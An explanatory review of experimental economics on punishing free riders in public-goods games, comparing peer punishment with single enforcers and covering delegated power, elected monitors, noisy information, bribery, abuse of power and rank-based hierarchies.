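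Herrmann and colleagues found that antisocial punishment was rare in Boston but common in Athens and Muscat. Average losses would probably have been larger if the same 360 sets of conditions had been tested in Athens and Muscat. Chat might do more good there, by letting players agree on a common standard, or it might lead to more quarrels.

The experiment also tested only punishment among equals. Every player could punish every other, so several people could punish the same offender, free riders could retaliate in the next round, and anyone could punish contributors. Giving only one person the power to punish would remove some of these dangers, but the group would then depend on how that person used it.

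## Whether one enforcer does better than many

When every member can punish, they may together punish a free rider more than necessary. Suppose the four contributors in the running example each decide independently to cancel a free rider's gain of 14 tokens. Each spends 4.7 tokens, and together that is enough to destroy 56 tokens, more than the 44 the free rider has. A sole enforcer would spend 4.7 tokens to destroy 14. But if the enforcer doesn't notice the free rider or doesn't want to spend the tokens, nobody else can punish the free rider.

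The hired gun avoided this danger because it was a computer program that always followed its rule. Experimenters have to give power to a person who can choose not to use it to find out whether concentrating power itself helps.

### Four experiments

In 2009, Rick O'Gorman, Joseph Henrich and Mark Van Vugt compared groups in which every member could punish with groups in which only one member could, with a new punisher chosen at random each round. Both arrangements raised contributions, and the difference between them was not significant. Groups with a single punisher earned more because they punished less.

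In 2012, by contrast, Jeffrey Carpenter, Shachar Kariv and Andrew Schotter found that groups did better with many punishers than with one. Players contributed 56 percent of their tokens when everyone could punish and 33 percent when only one person could. They also earned less with a sole punisher.

Nosenzo and Sefton then ran their own test with 150 people in Nottingham, in groups of three that stayed together for ten rounds. Each player had 20 tokens. A player earned 3 points for each token they kept, while each token contributed gave every member 2 points, an MPCR of 0.67. Each group also received 24 tokens a round that members could keep or spend on punishment. Either each member held 8 of these tokens, or one randomly chosen member held all 24 for the whole game. Each token spent on punishment reduced both the punisher's and the target's earnings by 3 points.

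Players contributed 43 percent of their tokens when nobody could punish, 55 percent when only one person could, and 89 percent when everyone could. Groups with one punisher did not do significantly better than groups without punishment.

*Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016) provides a fourth comparison. Groups of five at the University of Bonn played 30 rounds. Four members each had 20 tokens to contribute, with an MPCR of 0.4. The fifth, the authority, received the same return from the pool but could not contribute. In half of the groups only the authority could punish, and in the other half only the four contributors could.

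Fischer and colleagues made punishment equally expensive with one enforcer and with many. Each punishment point took 3 tokens from the target and 2 from the rest of the group. When everyone could see exactly what the others had given, contributions were close to the maximum under both arrangements, and neither punishment nor earnings differed significantly between the two.

| Experiment | The sole enforcer | Contributions |
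|---|---|---|
| O'Gorman and colleagues | A new random member each round | No significant difference |
| Carpenter and colleagues | The same member throughout | 56% with many, 33% with one |
| Nosenzo and Sefton | The same random member throughout | 89% with many, 55% with one |
| Fischer and colleagues | A random person who doesn't contribute | Near 100% with both |

Concentrating power never raised contributions in these four experiments, and in two of them it lowered contributions a lot. Its only clear benefit was that less was spent on punishment.

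### A gamble on one person

The sole punishers in Nottingham had enough power to make free riding unprofitable. A free rider gained 20 points by keeping everything, and the punisher could destroy up to 72. The punishers also had a reason to use this power, since a free rider who started contributing everything would bring them 40 points a round. Some did use it, and in four of the ten groups, members contributed everything about as often as in groups where everyone could punish. The other six groups looked like groups without any punishment.

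Suppose 40 percent of people make good enforcers. A group with one permanent enforcer, drawn at random, has a 40 percent chance of getting a good one. If all members can punish, the group needs only one good enforcer among them, and the chance of having at least one is 78 percent in a group of three and 92 percent in a group of five. This is close to what happened in Nottingham, where nine of the ten groups with peer punishment had full contributions at least half the time.

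Rotation provides some of the same protection, which Nosenzo and Sefton think may explain why O'Gorman's sole punishers did better than Carpenter's. A bad enforcer does harm for one round and then loses the job. If 40 percent of enforcers are good and nobody can tell in advance which ones, a free rider in the running example faces punishment in two rounds out of five. A fine of 35 tokens is then enough to deter free riding, which is heavy but less than the 44 tokens a free rider among contributors has to lose. A permanent enforcer who never punishes would not deter free riding, however large the fine.

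A permanent enforcer who is also a member has another advantage over the rest, because nobody can fine them. In a group of three, the average contribution can't exceed 67 percent if the enforcer keeps everything, even if the other two give all they have. Under rotation this exemption lasts only one round at a time. (Whether enforcers abuse their position is a larger subject, which the next section takes up.)

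The cost of punishment also matters. Fischer and colleagues point out that punishing was expensive in O'Gorman's experiment and cheap in Carpenter's. The more it costs to punish, the more a group saves by having one punisher instead of several who duplicate each other's punishments. That would help explain why only O'Gorman's groups did better with a sole punisher.

Peers also do much better in some games than in others, and where they get a good return on punishment, a sole enforcer has little room to improve on them. With Nottingham's high MPCR, two peers each had to spend 10 points to cancel a free rider's gain, and each got back 40 points if the free rider then contributed everything. In the running example, where each token spent destroys one token, four peers would each spend 3.5 tokens and get back 6.

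### Carrots, and control of the pool

An enforcer can also reward people instead of fining them. Nosenzo and Sefton tested this in another 20 groups, where each token spent on a reward transferred 3 points from the giver to the recipient. Contributions averaged 45 percent when everyone could reward and 56 percent when only one person could, and neither figure differed significantly from the 43 percent without rewards. Contributors who went unrewarded tended to give less in the next round, and rewards did little to change the behavior of people who gave less than the others.

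Leaders seem to prefer rewards to punishment, at least at first. Gürerk and two colleagues let team leaders choose between the two, and almost all began with rewards. Contributions fell over the rounds under rewards and rose under punishment, and the leaders gradually switched to punishment.

A leader is much more effective when they control the shared good itself. In an experiment by Eline van der Heijden and colleagues (2009), a team leader could see what everyone had contributed and decided how to divide the output. Contributions were 73 percent higher and earnings 37 percent higher than in teams that divided the output equally.

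The running example shows why this is so effective. If four players contribute everything, the pool pays out 120 tokens. A leader who divides these among the contributors and gives the free rider nothing leaves the free rider with 20 tokens and each contributor with 30, which is what contributors would have received if everyone had contributed. Nobody pays to punish, and no tokens are wasted. This works only if the leader can exclude people from the good, which is by definition impossible with a true public good. The leader must also be fair, since cooperation broke down in teams whose leaders divided the output unfairly.

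### When the enforcer can't see clearly

Enforcers in most experiments know exactly what everyone contributed, but real enforcers make mistakes. This changes how much punishment a group needs, whoever carries it out. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) calculated the smallest fine that deters free riding when information is unreliable. Players in their game contribute an even number from 0 to 20. With probability λ, everyone sees a player's true contribution. Otherwise, they see one of the other ten possible numbers, chosen at random.

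Suppose the running example works this way, and the fine is proportional to the number of tokens a player seems to have withheld. A player who gives everything still looks like a free rider now and then, and pays an average fine of 11(1 − λ) times the rate per token. A player who gives nothing sometimes looks generous. The expected difference between them is 22λ − 2 times the rate. This has to be at least the 14 tokens gained by free riding, so the rate must be

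$$k = \frac{7}{11\lambda - 1}$$

The table shows what happens if everyone contributes everything and the group still imposes these fines, assuming that each token spent on punishment destroys three and that the members share the cost.

| Signals that are correct | Fine per token apparently withheld | Average fine on a full contributor | Each player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0 | 30 |
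| 90% | 0.79 | 0.9 | 28.8 |
| 75% | 0.97 | 2.7 | 26.5 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 8.6 | 18.6 |

When signals are right half the time, deterrence costs more than the public good is worth, and the players would do better to keep their 20 tokens. Deterrence is worthwhile with somewhat better signals, but only if players accept mistaken fines without retaliating.

A sole authority might cope better with unreliable signals, because it has nobody to retaliate against and nobody suspects it of settling scores. Fischer and colleagues tested this by repeating their comparison with signals that were right only 75 or 50 percent of the time. The full experiment had 240 students, with eight groups in each of the six conditions.

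Unreliable signals lowered contributions under both arrangements. At 50 percent accuracy, the two again did equally well, though both did badly. At 75 percent, peers punished far more than authorities in the first half of the game, which kept their contributions higher in the second half. But the cost of the extra punishment offset the benefit, and earnings did not differ significantly in either half.

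Fischer and colleagues have no good explanation for the peers' burst of punishment. Anger doesn't seem to explain it, because peers didn't punish more than the authority when signals were perfect. If people who have contributed resent free riders more than an authority who hasn't, they should have punished more in that case too.

The paper's title credits the monopoly with ending "perverse" punishment, meaning punishment of people who gave more than the group average. The evidence for this is good when signals are perfect, because peers then punished above-average contributors significantly more than people who gave exactly the average, and authorities did not. The evidence is much weaker when signals are 50 percent accurate. The estimated extra punishment of above-average contributors was larger for authorities than for peers, but it varied so much between groups that it was not statistically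 significant. Authorities with poor information seem to have punished almost at random, which is little better for the people punished.

In Nottingham, sole punishers fined above-average contributors more often than peers did. The enforcer's role in the game may explain the difference. Nottingham's enforcers were also expected to contribute, so generous members could make them look bad, and they didn't have to fear revenge. Bonn's authorities couldn't contribute, so nobody's generosity could make them look bad, and they gained from every token in the pool.

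With perfect signals, people who had given more than average usually gave less in the next round, whether or not their peers had fined them, but they tended to give more if an authority had fined them. Fischer and colleagues suggest that these contributors took an authority's fine as a demand to give more, and a peer's fine as spite.

### Replacing the person with a rule

Experiments with automatic punishers, which can't be lazy or spiteful, favor centralization more. *How to Organize Monitoring and Punishment* (Goeschl, Haberl and Soldà, 2023) analyzed 932 people who played online in groups of four for five rounds. Each had 10 tokens to contribute, with an MPCR of 0.4, and a deposit of 6 tokens. Anyone who gave less than 8 tokens could lose the deposit, but only if monitoring exposed them, which happened two times in three.

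The experiment varied who took the deposit. Under delegated punishment, an exposed player lost all 6 tokens automatically. Under peer punishment, each of the other three players could take 2 of the tokens at no cost to themselves. Under self-punishment, offenders lost their deposit only if they chose to give it up, which they did about 14 percent of the time.

Goeschl and colleagues also varied who paid for monitoring. Under one rule, each player chose whether to spend 1 token to learn what monitoring had revealed. Under the other, everyone had to pay the token. In a control group without monitoring, players gave 6.6 tokens and earned 19.5 a round.

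| Who punished | Contribution, optional fee | Contribution, compulsory fee | Earnings, optional fee | Earnings, compulsory fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The offender | 6.8 | 6.5 | 20.2 | 19.6 |
| Peers | 7.0 | 7.2 | 19.9 | 19.7 |
| An automatic rule | 7.9 | 7.8 | 20.4 | 19.8 |

The automatic rule produced the highest contributions under both kinds of monitoring. Its advantage reflects the certainty of punishment more than the number of enforcers. Peers could punish for free, and the rules prevented them from punishing anyone who had given 8 tokens or more, yet their punishment rate was only 47 percent. A player who gave nothing could therefore expect to lose 4 tokens under the automatic rule but only about 2 under peer punishment. A single human enforcer who forgave half the offenders would probably have done no better than the peers.

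Even under the automatic rule, a selfish player would have done better on average by giving nothing, which saved 4.8 tokens compared with giving 8 and carried an expected fine of 4. The rule worked because many players were willing to give anyway, as they were under the weak institution in Mekvabishvili's experiment.

Higher contributions again did not raise earnings much. When Goeschl and colleagues pooled the two kinds of monitoring, earnings did not differ significantly between automatic, peer and self-punishment. The monitoring fee did affect earnings. Players who could choose whether to pay it did so only about 55 percent of the time and still learned enough to sustain the same contributions, so groups with optional monitoring earned significantly more. With an automatic punisher, only one player needs to pay for monitoring, so three of every four compulsory fees were unnecessary.

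### Elected or drawn by lot

Experimenters chose most of the human enforcers so far at random to isolate the effect of concentrating power. But real groups rarely pick officials at random from people who may not want the job.

In an experiment in Uganda that Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman reported in 2011, farmers played a public-goods game in which a monitor could punish them but neither contributed to the pool nor received a share of it. A lottery picked the monitor in some groups, while in others the members elected one of their own after two trial rounds. Elected and randomly chosen monitors punished in much the same way, but farmers contributed more under the monitors they had elected.

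Because the punishment was so similar, better policing can't explain the elected monitors' success. The farmers apparently gave more weight to an authority they considered legitimate. This deference may extend beyond the game. *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri, 2012) reports on 1,541 farmers from 50 communities, all members of farmers' organizations that face a similar dilemma. Those who deferred to authority in the game also cooperated more in their organization. This is only a correlation, and dutiful people might do both regardless of elections.

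Elections can also work by putting better people in charge. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon let groups elect a leader who decided what everybody contributed. The groups reached full provision of the good, mainly because they chose leaders who cared about others and replaced those who didn't demand full contributions. In a few cases, a bare majority elected someone who made the minority pay for everyone. A majority gains little by doing this in the running example. Three players who contribute nothing and make the other two contribute everything earn 32 tokens each instead of 30, while the other two are left with 12.

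Legitimacy and selection are hard to separate, because an election changes both who holds power and how people feel about it. One way to separate them is to hold the rule constant. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman did this in 2010 with a policy that made free riding unattractive. The policy raised cooperation more when players had chosen it democratically than when the experimenters imposed it.

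*Endogenous Institutions a network experiment* (2023) found something similar for monitors who relied on players' concern for their reputation. In groups whose members had few links to each other, contributions were 8.6 percent higher when the group elected a well-connected monitor than when the experimenters appointed one. Contributions rose more, by 22 percent, when such groups voted to have no monitor. Letting a group choose may therefore matter more than giving it an enforcer, at least when the group feels confident enough to do without one.

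### Letting members hand over their power

A group can create a leader without a formal election by backing the person who already does the punishing. In 2016 Jörg Gross, Zsombor Méder, Sanae Okamoto-Barth and Arno Riedl published an experiment in which a central enforcer could emerge this way.

Their 350 participants, students at Maastricht University, played the same game as the running example in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. After contributing, players could assign each other up to 10 punishment points at a cost of 1 token each. Each point destroyed as many tokens as the punisher's power, which started at 1, so a player with a power of 3 destroyed 3 tokens for each token spent.

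At the start of each round, players could give any part of their power to other members, in steps of a tenth. Giving power away cost nothing, and players could take it back in the next round. These transfers changed who held power, but the group's total stayed at 5. Everyone could see how power was distributed before deciding what to contribute.

With a power of 1, nobody can cancel a free rider's 14-token gain alone, because 10 points destroy only 10 tokens. Four contributors could cancel it together for 3.5 tokens each. Someone with a power of 1.4 could do it alone, and reaching that power would take only one supporter giving up 0.4 of their own. The table shows how much the cost falls as one person receives more power.

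| Punisher's power | Cost of canceling the free rider's gain | Rounds of full contribution that repay the punisher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1 |

Delegation doesn't change how much each token of damage hurts the free rider. But a punisher with all five units of power gets back more than twice the cost in a single round if the free rider starts contributing. Delegation can therefore make punishment profitable for the punisher, and members who don't like to punish can help at no cost by delegating their power.

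Gross and colleagues compared three conditions. In 16 groups, everyone kept a power of 1 throughout. In 27 groups, members could transfer power freely. Each of these 27 had a twin group that went through the same changes in power each round, but whose members had no choice in them. If the second member of the original group received 1.5 units of power in round eight, so did the second member of the twin group, even if that person had never contributed or punished anyone.

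Players in all three conditions began by contributing about half their tokens. Where power stayed equal, contributions then fell by about 0.28 tokens a round. Where members could transfer power, contributions rose by about 0.18 a round, and earnings grew faster than in the other two conditions. In the twin groups, contributions fell by an estimated 0.06 a round, which was not significantly different from the decline in groups with equal power.

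More than a third of the students gave away some of their power at the first opportunity, and most of the transferred power came from people who punished less than average. Those who had contributed at least the average in the first round, or had punished free riders in the second, received more power, although nobody knew during those rounds that power would become transferable. Members who handed over power weren't punished for it, so the others apparently didn't see delegation as second-order free riding.

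Free riders responded to the shift in power before anyone punished them. The other members raised their contributions more when the strongest member's power had grown more since the last round. This helped keep costs down, and spending on punishment fell fastest in the groups with free transfers.

The most powerful members earned less than the rest of their group, and Gross and colleagues conclude that selfishness wasn't driving them. They are probably right, but the lower earnings don't prove it. A punisher who pays 2.8 tokens to gain 6 earns less than members who gain 6 without paying, but still more than if nobody had punished.

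With free transfers, contributions rose in 17 of the 27 groups and fell in the other ten. The two sets of groups had started out equally cooperative, and for most of the game their members gave away similar amounts of power. But in the successful groups, more and more power went to one person who reliably punished free riders. In the others, members passed power around in circles or gave it to people who didn't use it well. Cause and effect may run both ways, because a group in which cooperation is collapsing may have nobody reliable left to support.

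The twin groups show that unequal power by itself accomplishes little. But in these groups power no longer went to the people best suited to use it, and members also had no say in who got it, so the comparison can't show how much each change mattered. The Ugandan result suggests that consent matters on its own, while the ten failures suggest that consent isn't enough if people choose badly. A further condition, in which members nominate someone but a computer gives the power to a different, equally reliable punisher, could separate the two effects.

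### When people choose a central punisher

The students in Gross's study could create a leader but couldn't leave the group. Nicklisch and colleagues let people move between three communities, much as in Gürerk's experiments, but one had a central authority. They recruited 330 people in Bonn and divided them into populations of ten citizens and one authority. The game lasted 32 rounds, and every four rounds each citizen chose to play without punishment, with peer punishment, or under the authority. Each citizen had 20 tokens, and the multiplier was 1.6.

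The authority was chosen at random and kept the role. It earned the average of what its citizens made from the public-goods game and paid nothing for punishing, so it gained when contributions were high and saved nothing by punishing less. Signals about contributions were right 100, 90 or 50 percent of the time.

Nicklisch and colleagues expected people to favor peer punishment when signals were perfect, the authority when signals were slightly unreliable, and no punishment when they were very unreliable. The first and last predictions were correct, but when signals were 90 percent accurate, the three communities attracted similar numbers of people, with the authority only slightly ahead.

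| Correct signals | Contribution, no punishment | Contribution, peers | Contribution, authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.8 | 18.4 | 14.4 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 9.8 | 9.0 |

Peer punishment had the highest contributions and earnings at every level of signal accuracy, though its lead over the authority in earnings was significant only with perfect signals. These figures don't show how each system would perform with the same people, because cooperative citizens may have preferred one community to another.

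The authorities punished less than peers did, although fines cost them nothing. When signals were at least 90 percent accurate, the authorities punished low contributors about as much as deterrence required, while peers, who had to pay to punish, punished them considerably more. At 90 percent accuracy, a citizen who had contributed everything received an average of 0.48 units of punishment a round from peers and 0.27 from the authority.

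Citizens who saw contributors being punished, under either system, were more likely to move to the other one. Punishment of free riders had no such effect on the choice between peers and the authority. With perfect signals, full contributors received almost no punishment under either system, so they had little need for an authority's protection.

The authorities varied a great deal. Nicklisch and colleagues called an authority "good" if it punished people with above-average signals less often than peers in the same population did. With 90 percent accuracy, only four of the ten authorities were good, but they clearly attracted more citizens than either alternative in the final rounds. Bad authorities attracted few people and kept losing the ones they had. With perfect signals, even good authorities did not attract a majority.

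Four populations is a small sample. The pattern also held when Nicklisch and colleagues replaced the two categories with a continuous measure of restraint, but only at 90 percent accuracy. A central punisher seems most attractive when mistakes are common enough to start quarrels among equals but rare enough for a careful enforcer to avoid most of them.

These citizens could escape a bad authority only by leaving, because they could not vote it out. In a 2013 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Tony Williams, people could choose a community whose members elected the punisher. The members elected punishers who did not punish high contributors, and cooperation was high.

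## Whether those with the power to punish serve the group

Most of the enforcers described so far had little to gain from doing the job badly. The hired gun was a computer program, the authorities in Bonn earned more when their citizens contributed more, and the monitors in Uganda had no stake in the pool. Real officials can often profit by breaking the rules they enforce on others, taking bribes or stealing from the common fund.

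### Enforcers who don't contribute

An enforcer can make everyone else contribute while contributing nothing. In the running example, the other four then earn 24 tokens each, 4 more than if nobody contributed. They keep some of that gain as long as the enforcer takes less than 4 tokens from each of them in other ways. But groups without an enforcer usually contribute about half their tokens at first, which earns each member about 25, slightly more than members earn under a selfish enforcer.

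In *Abuse of power*, Hoeft and Mill (2024) tested how people use the power to punish. In each group of four, one randomly chosen member was the only person who could punish, for all 30 rounds. Everyone had 20 tokens to contribute, and each token contributed returned 0.5 tokens to every member (an MPCR of 0.5). Punishing cost the punisher nothing. Some punishers had just enough power to make free riding no more profitable than contributing, while others could wipe out anyone's earnings. Hoeft and Mill counted a punishment as abuse if the person punished had contributed more than the punisher.

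More than 80 percent of punishers abused their power in this way at least once. That threshold is easy to meet, because each punisher had 90 opportunities and even giving 10 tokens and then fining someone who gave 11 counts as abuse. The differences between conditions are more informative. Punishers with more power abused it more over time. Letting everyone see what each member, including the punisher, had contributed substantially reduced abuse by the more powerful punishers but not by the others. The members couldn't fine the punisher, so punishers may have held back because they were ashamed to be seen breaking their own rule, or because they feared that the others would contribute less.

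### Bribery

*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes an experiment that Muthukrishna and three colleagues published in 2017. The 274 participants, recruited in Canada, played in groups of four to seven with 10 points each per round. The computer chose a new leader at random every round. Taxes paid for punishment, and any unused taxes were lost, so leaders had no personal reason to save them.

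In one version, members could give points to the leader as well as to the pool. For each member, the leader could then accept the offer, punish the member or do nothing, but could not both accept and punish. The instructions used neutral language and never called the payments bribes. According to Nautilus' *Why Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire*, members saw how the leader treated them but not how the leader treated the others.

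Contributions to the pool were 25 percent lower when bribery was possible. In the running example, a member's full contribution costs that member 14 tokens and is worth 6 to the leader, so any bribe between 6 and 14 tokens is better for both of them than the contribution.

Suppose the leader keeps 20 tokens and each of the other four pays a bribe of 10 instead of contributing. The leader ends with 60 tokens, compared with 44 if the four had contributed everything. The four end with 10 tokens each, compared with 24 if they had contributed everything and 20 if there had been no pool and no leader. Each bribe saves the payer 4 tokens but costs each of the other three members 6.

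With an MPCR above 0.5, a full contribution is worth more to the leader than it costs the member, so no bribe would benefit both. But Muthukrishna and his colleagues found that bribery reduced contributions at an MPCR of 0.6 as well as at 0.3. Their leaders decided what to do after the members had contributed, and usually lost the job in the next round, which probably explains the result. Punishing someone at that point earned the leader nothing, so even a small bribe was worth accepting.

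Some leaders could destroy 3 points for each tax point they spent, and others only 1. The stronger leaders had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe. They raised contributions when bribery was impossible and the MPCR was low, as advocates of a central authority would expect, but lowered contributions when bribery was possible. This complicates Hobbes's case for a ruler strong enough to frighten everyone into cooperating, because a ruler who can punish more severely can also demand larger bribes.

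Players who had lived in countries with a reputation for corruption tended to take more bribes in the game, while those with a family background in such countries tended to take fewer. The first effect was barely distinguishable from chance.

### A rule that protects contributors

Leaders in the Canadian experiment could punish anyone, including people who had contributed everything. A bribe could therefore spare a free rider a deserved fine (what economists call collusive bribery) or spare a contributor an undeserved one (harassment bribery). Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023), in *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law*, designed an experiment to separate the two kinds of bribery.

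In Bahía Blanca, Argentina, 244 students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of three citizens and one official. Each citizen had 20 points to contribute and received 0.39 points for each point in the pool. The official couldn't contribute and received only 0.13 points for each point in the pool. Punishing someone cost the official 2 points, however large the fine.

In half of the groups, each citizen could offer the official a bribe of 5 points, and an official who accepted it could not punish that citizen. The bribe was worth nearly twice the 2.6 points that the official gained from a citizen's full contribution. Freidin and colleagues also varied the limit on fines. Under one rule, an official could take no more than the citizen had withheld from the pool, so full contributors could not be fined. Under the other, the official could take everything the citizen had earned in that round's public-goods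 game.

Citizens contributed about 10 points on average when bribery was impossible and the rule protected contributors. They contributed nearly 40 percent less when bribery was possible and there was no protection. Neither bribery alone nor the lack of protection alone made a significant difference.

The table shows how many points officials took from citizens in the groups with bribery. "Higher contributors" are those who gave at least their group's average in that round.

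| | Contributors protected | Contributors unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Higher contributor, no bribe offered | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Higher contributor, bribe offered | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Lower contributor, no bribe offered | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Lower contributor, bribe offered | 2.0 | 3.1 |

With protection, a citizen could avoid most punishment by contributing or by offering a bribe. Those who didn't offer bribes contributed about 3.5 points more than citizens in groups without bribery, and those who did contributed about 4 points less, so the average hardly changed. Without protection, contributing was no longer enough to avoid punishment. High contributors who didn't offer a bribe lost 4.5 points on average, and high contributors bribed officials more often than they did with protection. Citizens who expect to pay a bribe whatever they contribute have a good reason to contribute less.

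Freidin and colleagues can't be sure that the officials were trying to extort money, because some may have fined high contributors to make them give even more. But the citizens seem to have taken the fines as extortion. Without protection, high contributors who had been fined were more likely to offer a bribe in the next round, whereas with protection they contributed more.

The protective rule may not be a complete remedy. Contributions declined significantly over the 20 rounds in both conditions with bribery, by between 0.15 and 0.19 points a round, but not in the conditions without it. In a longer game, collusive bribery might therefore have proved harmful too. Each condition also had only about 15 groups, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The rule is still much easier to adopt than a ban on bribery, because it only limits fines to what a person withheld. But it depends on reliable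 records of contributions, since an official who can falsify them can still threaten anyone.

### Watching the enforcer

People often propose transparency as a cure for corruption. Muthukrishna and his colleagues tested two forms in their bribery game. Under partial transparency, members could see how much the leader had contributed. Under full transparency, they could also see every member's contribution and bribe, without names, and how the leader responded. The table gives the effects on contributions in standard deviations.

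| MPCR and leader | Effect of allowing bribery | Effect of adding partial transparency | Effect of adding full transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, weak | –0.21 | –0.10 | About 0 |
| 0.3, strong | –0.53 | About 0 | +0.47 |
| 0.6, weak | –0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| 0.6, strong | –0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Full transparency reversed almost all the damage from bribery when the leader was strong and the MPCR was low. When both the leader's power and the MPCR were low, full transparency had no effect and partial transparency made things slightly worse. Muthukrishna argues that transparency lets people see what others are doing, which helps only if they already believe that bribery is wrong or can do something about it. Otherwise, they learn that everyone pays bribes and how much to offer.

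In Hoeft and Mill's study, transparency also worked only on the more powerful punishers. Weak punishers can do little to raise contributions even when they are honest, so revealing their behavior gives members little reason to contribute more.

Members of these groups could learn that their leader was corrupt, but they couldn't leave. *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) models what happens when players can leave. Two players meet under an umpire. Each pays the umpire a fee of 0.2 and can then spend 0.5 to give the other player 1. An honest umpire imposes a fine of 2 on anyone who gives nothing, while a corrupt umpire takes a bribe of 0.2 instead. Before paying the fee, players can spend 0.1 to find out whether the umpire is honest, and can leave if they don't like the answer. Players and umpires tend to copy whoever earns more.

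Corruption in this model rises and falls in a cycle:

1. While umpires are honest, cooperators who don't check them save 0.1 and displace those who do.
2. Since hardly anyone checks, corrupt umpires keep their customers and also collect bribes from the occasional free rider. Other umpires copy them.
3. Under corrupt umpires, free riding costs a bribe of 0.2 while cooperating costs 0.5, so free riders take over.
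4. Cooperators who check their umpires then spread, because they refuse to play under corrupt ones and lose only the 0.1 they spent on checking. They come to make up three quarters of the players, and free riders who don't check make up the rest.
5. A corrupt umpire now earns money only when two free riders meet, which happens one time in 16, and averages 0.05 units per pair. An honest umpire would earn 0.4 from every pair. Honest umpires return, people stop checking, and the cycle starts again.

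Honest umpires can make this comeback only if checking is cheap enough. If *f* is the fee, *B* the bribe and *h* the cost of checking, the condition is

$$h < \sqrt{f\,(f+B)}$$

In the example the limit is about 0.28, so a cost of 0.1 is low enough. In a population with ten umpires, where people rarely experiment, about 72 percent of umpires are honest in the long run. In larger populations, or if people experiment more, the swings can fade, leaving a steady level of corruption.

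Lee and colleagues acknowledge that regular cycles of corruption are hard to find in the real world. The model's more useful lesson is that transparency works because umpires risk losing their customers. A trader can avoid a country whose judges take bribes, but the people who live there often can't, so learning the truth about a judge may change little for them.

### Theft and waste

An administrator who controls the pool can also steal from it. Suppose all five players contribute everything, and the administrator takes 20 of the 100 tokens before the rest is multiplied and shared. Every player's payout from the pool falls by 6 tokens, but the administrator still gains 14 overall, and the group loses 10. If the same 20 tokens had been wasted, every player would also have lost 6, but the group would have lost 30.

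In *Inefficiency is worse for cooperation than corruption*, Povitkina, Martinangeli and Jagers (2026) compared how people in Germany and Romania responded to theft and waste. People contributed much less when the system wasted money than when an administrator could steal it. The researchers had expected the opposite, because theft is deliberate and breaks a moral rule. An honest but wasteful authority may therefore discourage contributions more than a dishonest one, possibly because stolen tokens still benefit somebody in the group.

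### Demanding more than a fair share

Enforcers can use the threat of punishment to demand extra work as well as money. Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah (2012), in *Hierarchy, Coercion, and Exploitation*, studied this in pairs of a senior and a junior worker. The junior's effort could range from 0 to 10, and each unit of effort moved 2 units of money from the junior to the senior. An effort of 3 left each with 18. Because effort only transferred earnings between the two players, this was not a public-goods game.

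In each of ten rounds, the senior suggested a level of effort, the junior chose one, and the senior could then pay 0.2 units to destroy 1 unit of the junior's earnings. In half of the pairs, the junior knew how effort affected both players' earnings. In the other half, the junior knew only that more effort helped the senior.

| | Junior knows the senior's earnings formula | Junior doesn't know it |
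|---|---|---|
| Effort the senior suggested | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Effort the junior chose | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Junior's earnings after punishment | 15.5 | 12.4 |

Seniors asked for more than an equal split and punished juniors who refused, whether or not the juniors knew the formula. Juniors who knew it still chose an effort of about 3 on average, so the seniors gained nothing from their demands. Juniors who didn't know it worked a little harder than an equal split required. But many of them seem to have suspected that the senior was asking too much, and they fell further short of the senior's suggestions than the informed juniors did.

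The seniors gained little from the juniors' ignorance. After paying for punishment, they earned about 0.9 units more a round than seniors with informed partners, while the juniors earned 3 units less than informed juniors. Most of the juniors' loss came from heavier punishment, which didn't make them work harder. In a questionnaire, seniors also rated an excessive demand as more socially acceptable if the junior couldn't tell that it was excessive.

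After ten rounds the two players swapped roles, and juniors who had been exploited were more likely to try to exploit their former seniors. Rotating the job of enforcer may therefore lead exploited players to retaliate when their turn comes.

### Rank without the power to punish

Some experiments on hierarchy give high-ranking players more of the proceeds, or control over how to divide them, but no power to punish. These experiments can't show whether enforcers serve the group, although people sometimes cite them as evidence against hierarchy in general.

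Cronin, Acheson and colleagues (2015), in *Hierarchy is Detrimental for Human Cooperation*, ranked people in groups of ten, either by their scores on computer tasks or at random. Pairs then played a game in which each player had 20 units. If the two together contributed at least 20, they received 40 to share. Otherwise they lost whatever they had put in. The higher-ranked player proposed how to divide the 40. If the other refused, a lottery gave the whole amount to one of them, with better odds for the higher-ranked player.

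Pairs in ranked groups reached the minimum less often than pairs in unranked groups, mainly because lower-ranked players contributed less. This was equally true whether ranks were random or earned. Lower-ranked players had good reason to contribute less. When the lowest-ranked player meets the highest, a purely selfish proposer should offer only 4 of the 40 units, so a low-ranked player who had contributed 10 would lose 6. Proposers were more generous than that when the gap in rank was large, but contributors still had no guarantee of a fair share.

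Higher-ranked players contributed more to make up the difference, but often not enough. Someone who expected to keep 36 of the 40 units could have contributed all 20 alone and still gained 16. The failures therefore came partly from the unequal division and partly from the two players' inability to agree on who would contribute.

In *Collaborative hierarchy maintains cooperation in asymmetric games*, Antonioni, Pereda and colleagues (2018) gave high-ranking players a larger share but no control over anyone else's. Some players earned their rank in a public-goods game, based on either their own earnings or their group's total, while others were ranked at random. Players then played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, where the top rank multiplied a player's earnings by 5 and the bottom rank by 2.

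People cooperated less when rank depended on individual earnings. When it depended on group earnings, they cooperated about as much as people with random ranks. Antonioni and colleagues think players treated rank as a sign of how someone had behaved. Free riders tend to earn the most in their group, so a high rank based on individual earnings suggested a free rider, while one based on group earnings suggested a cooperator.

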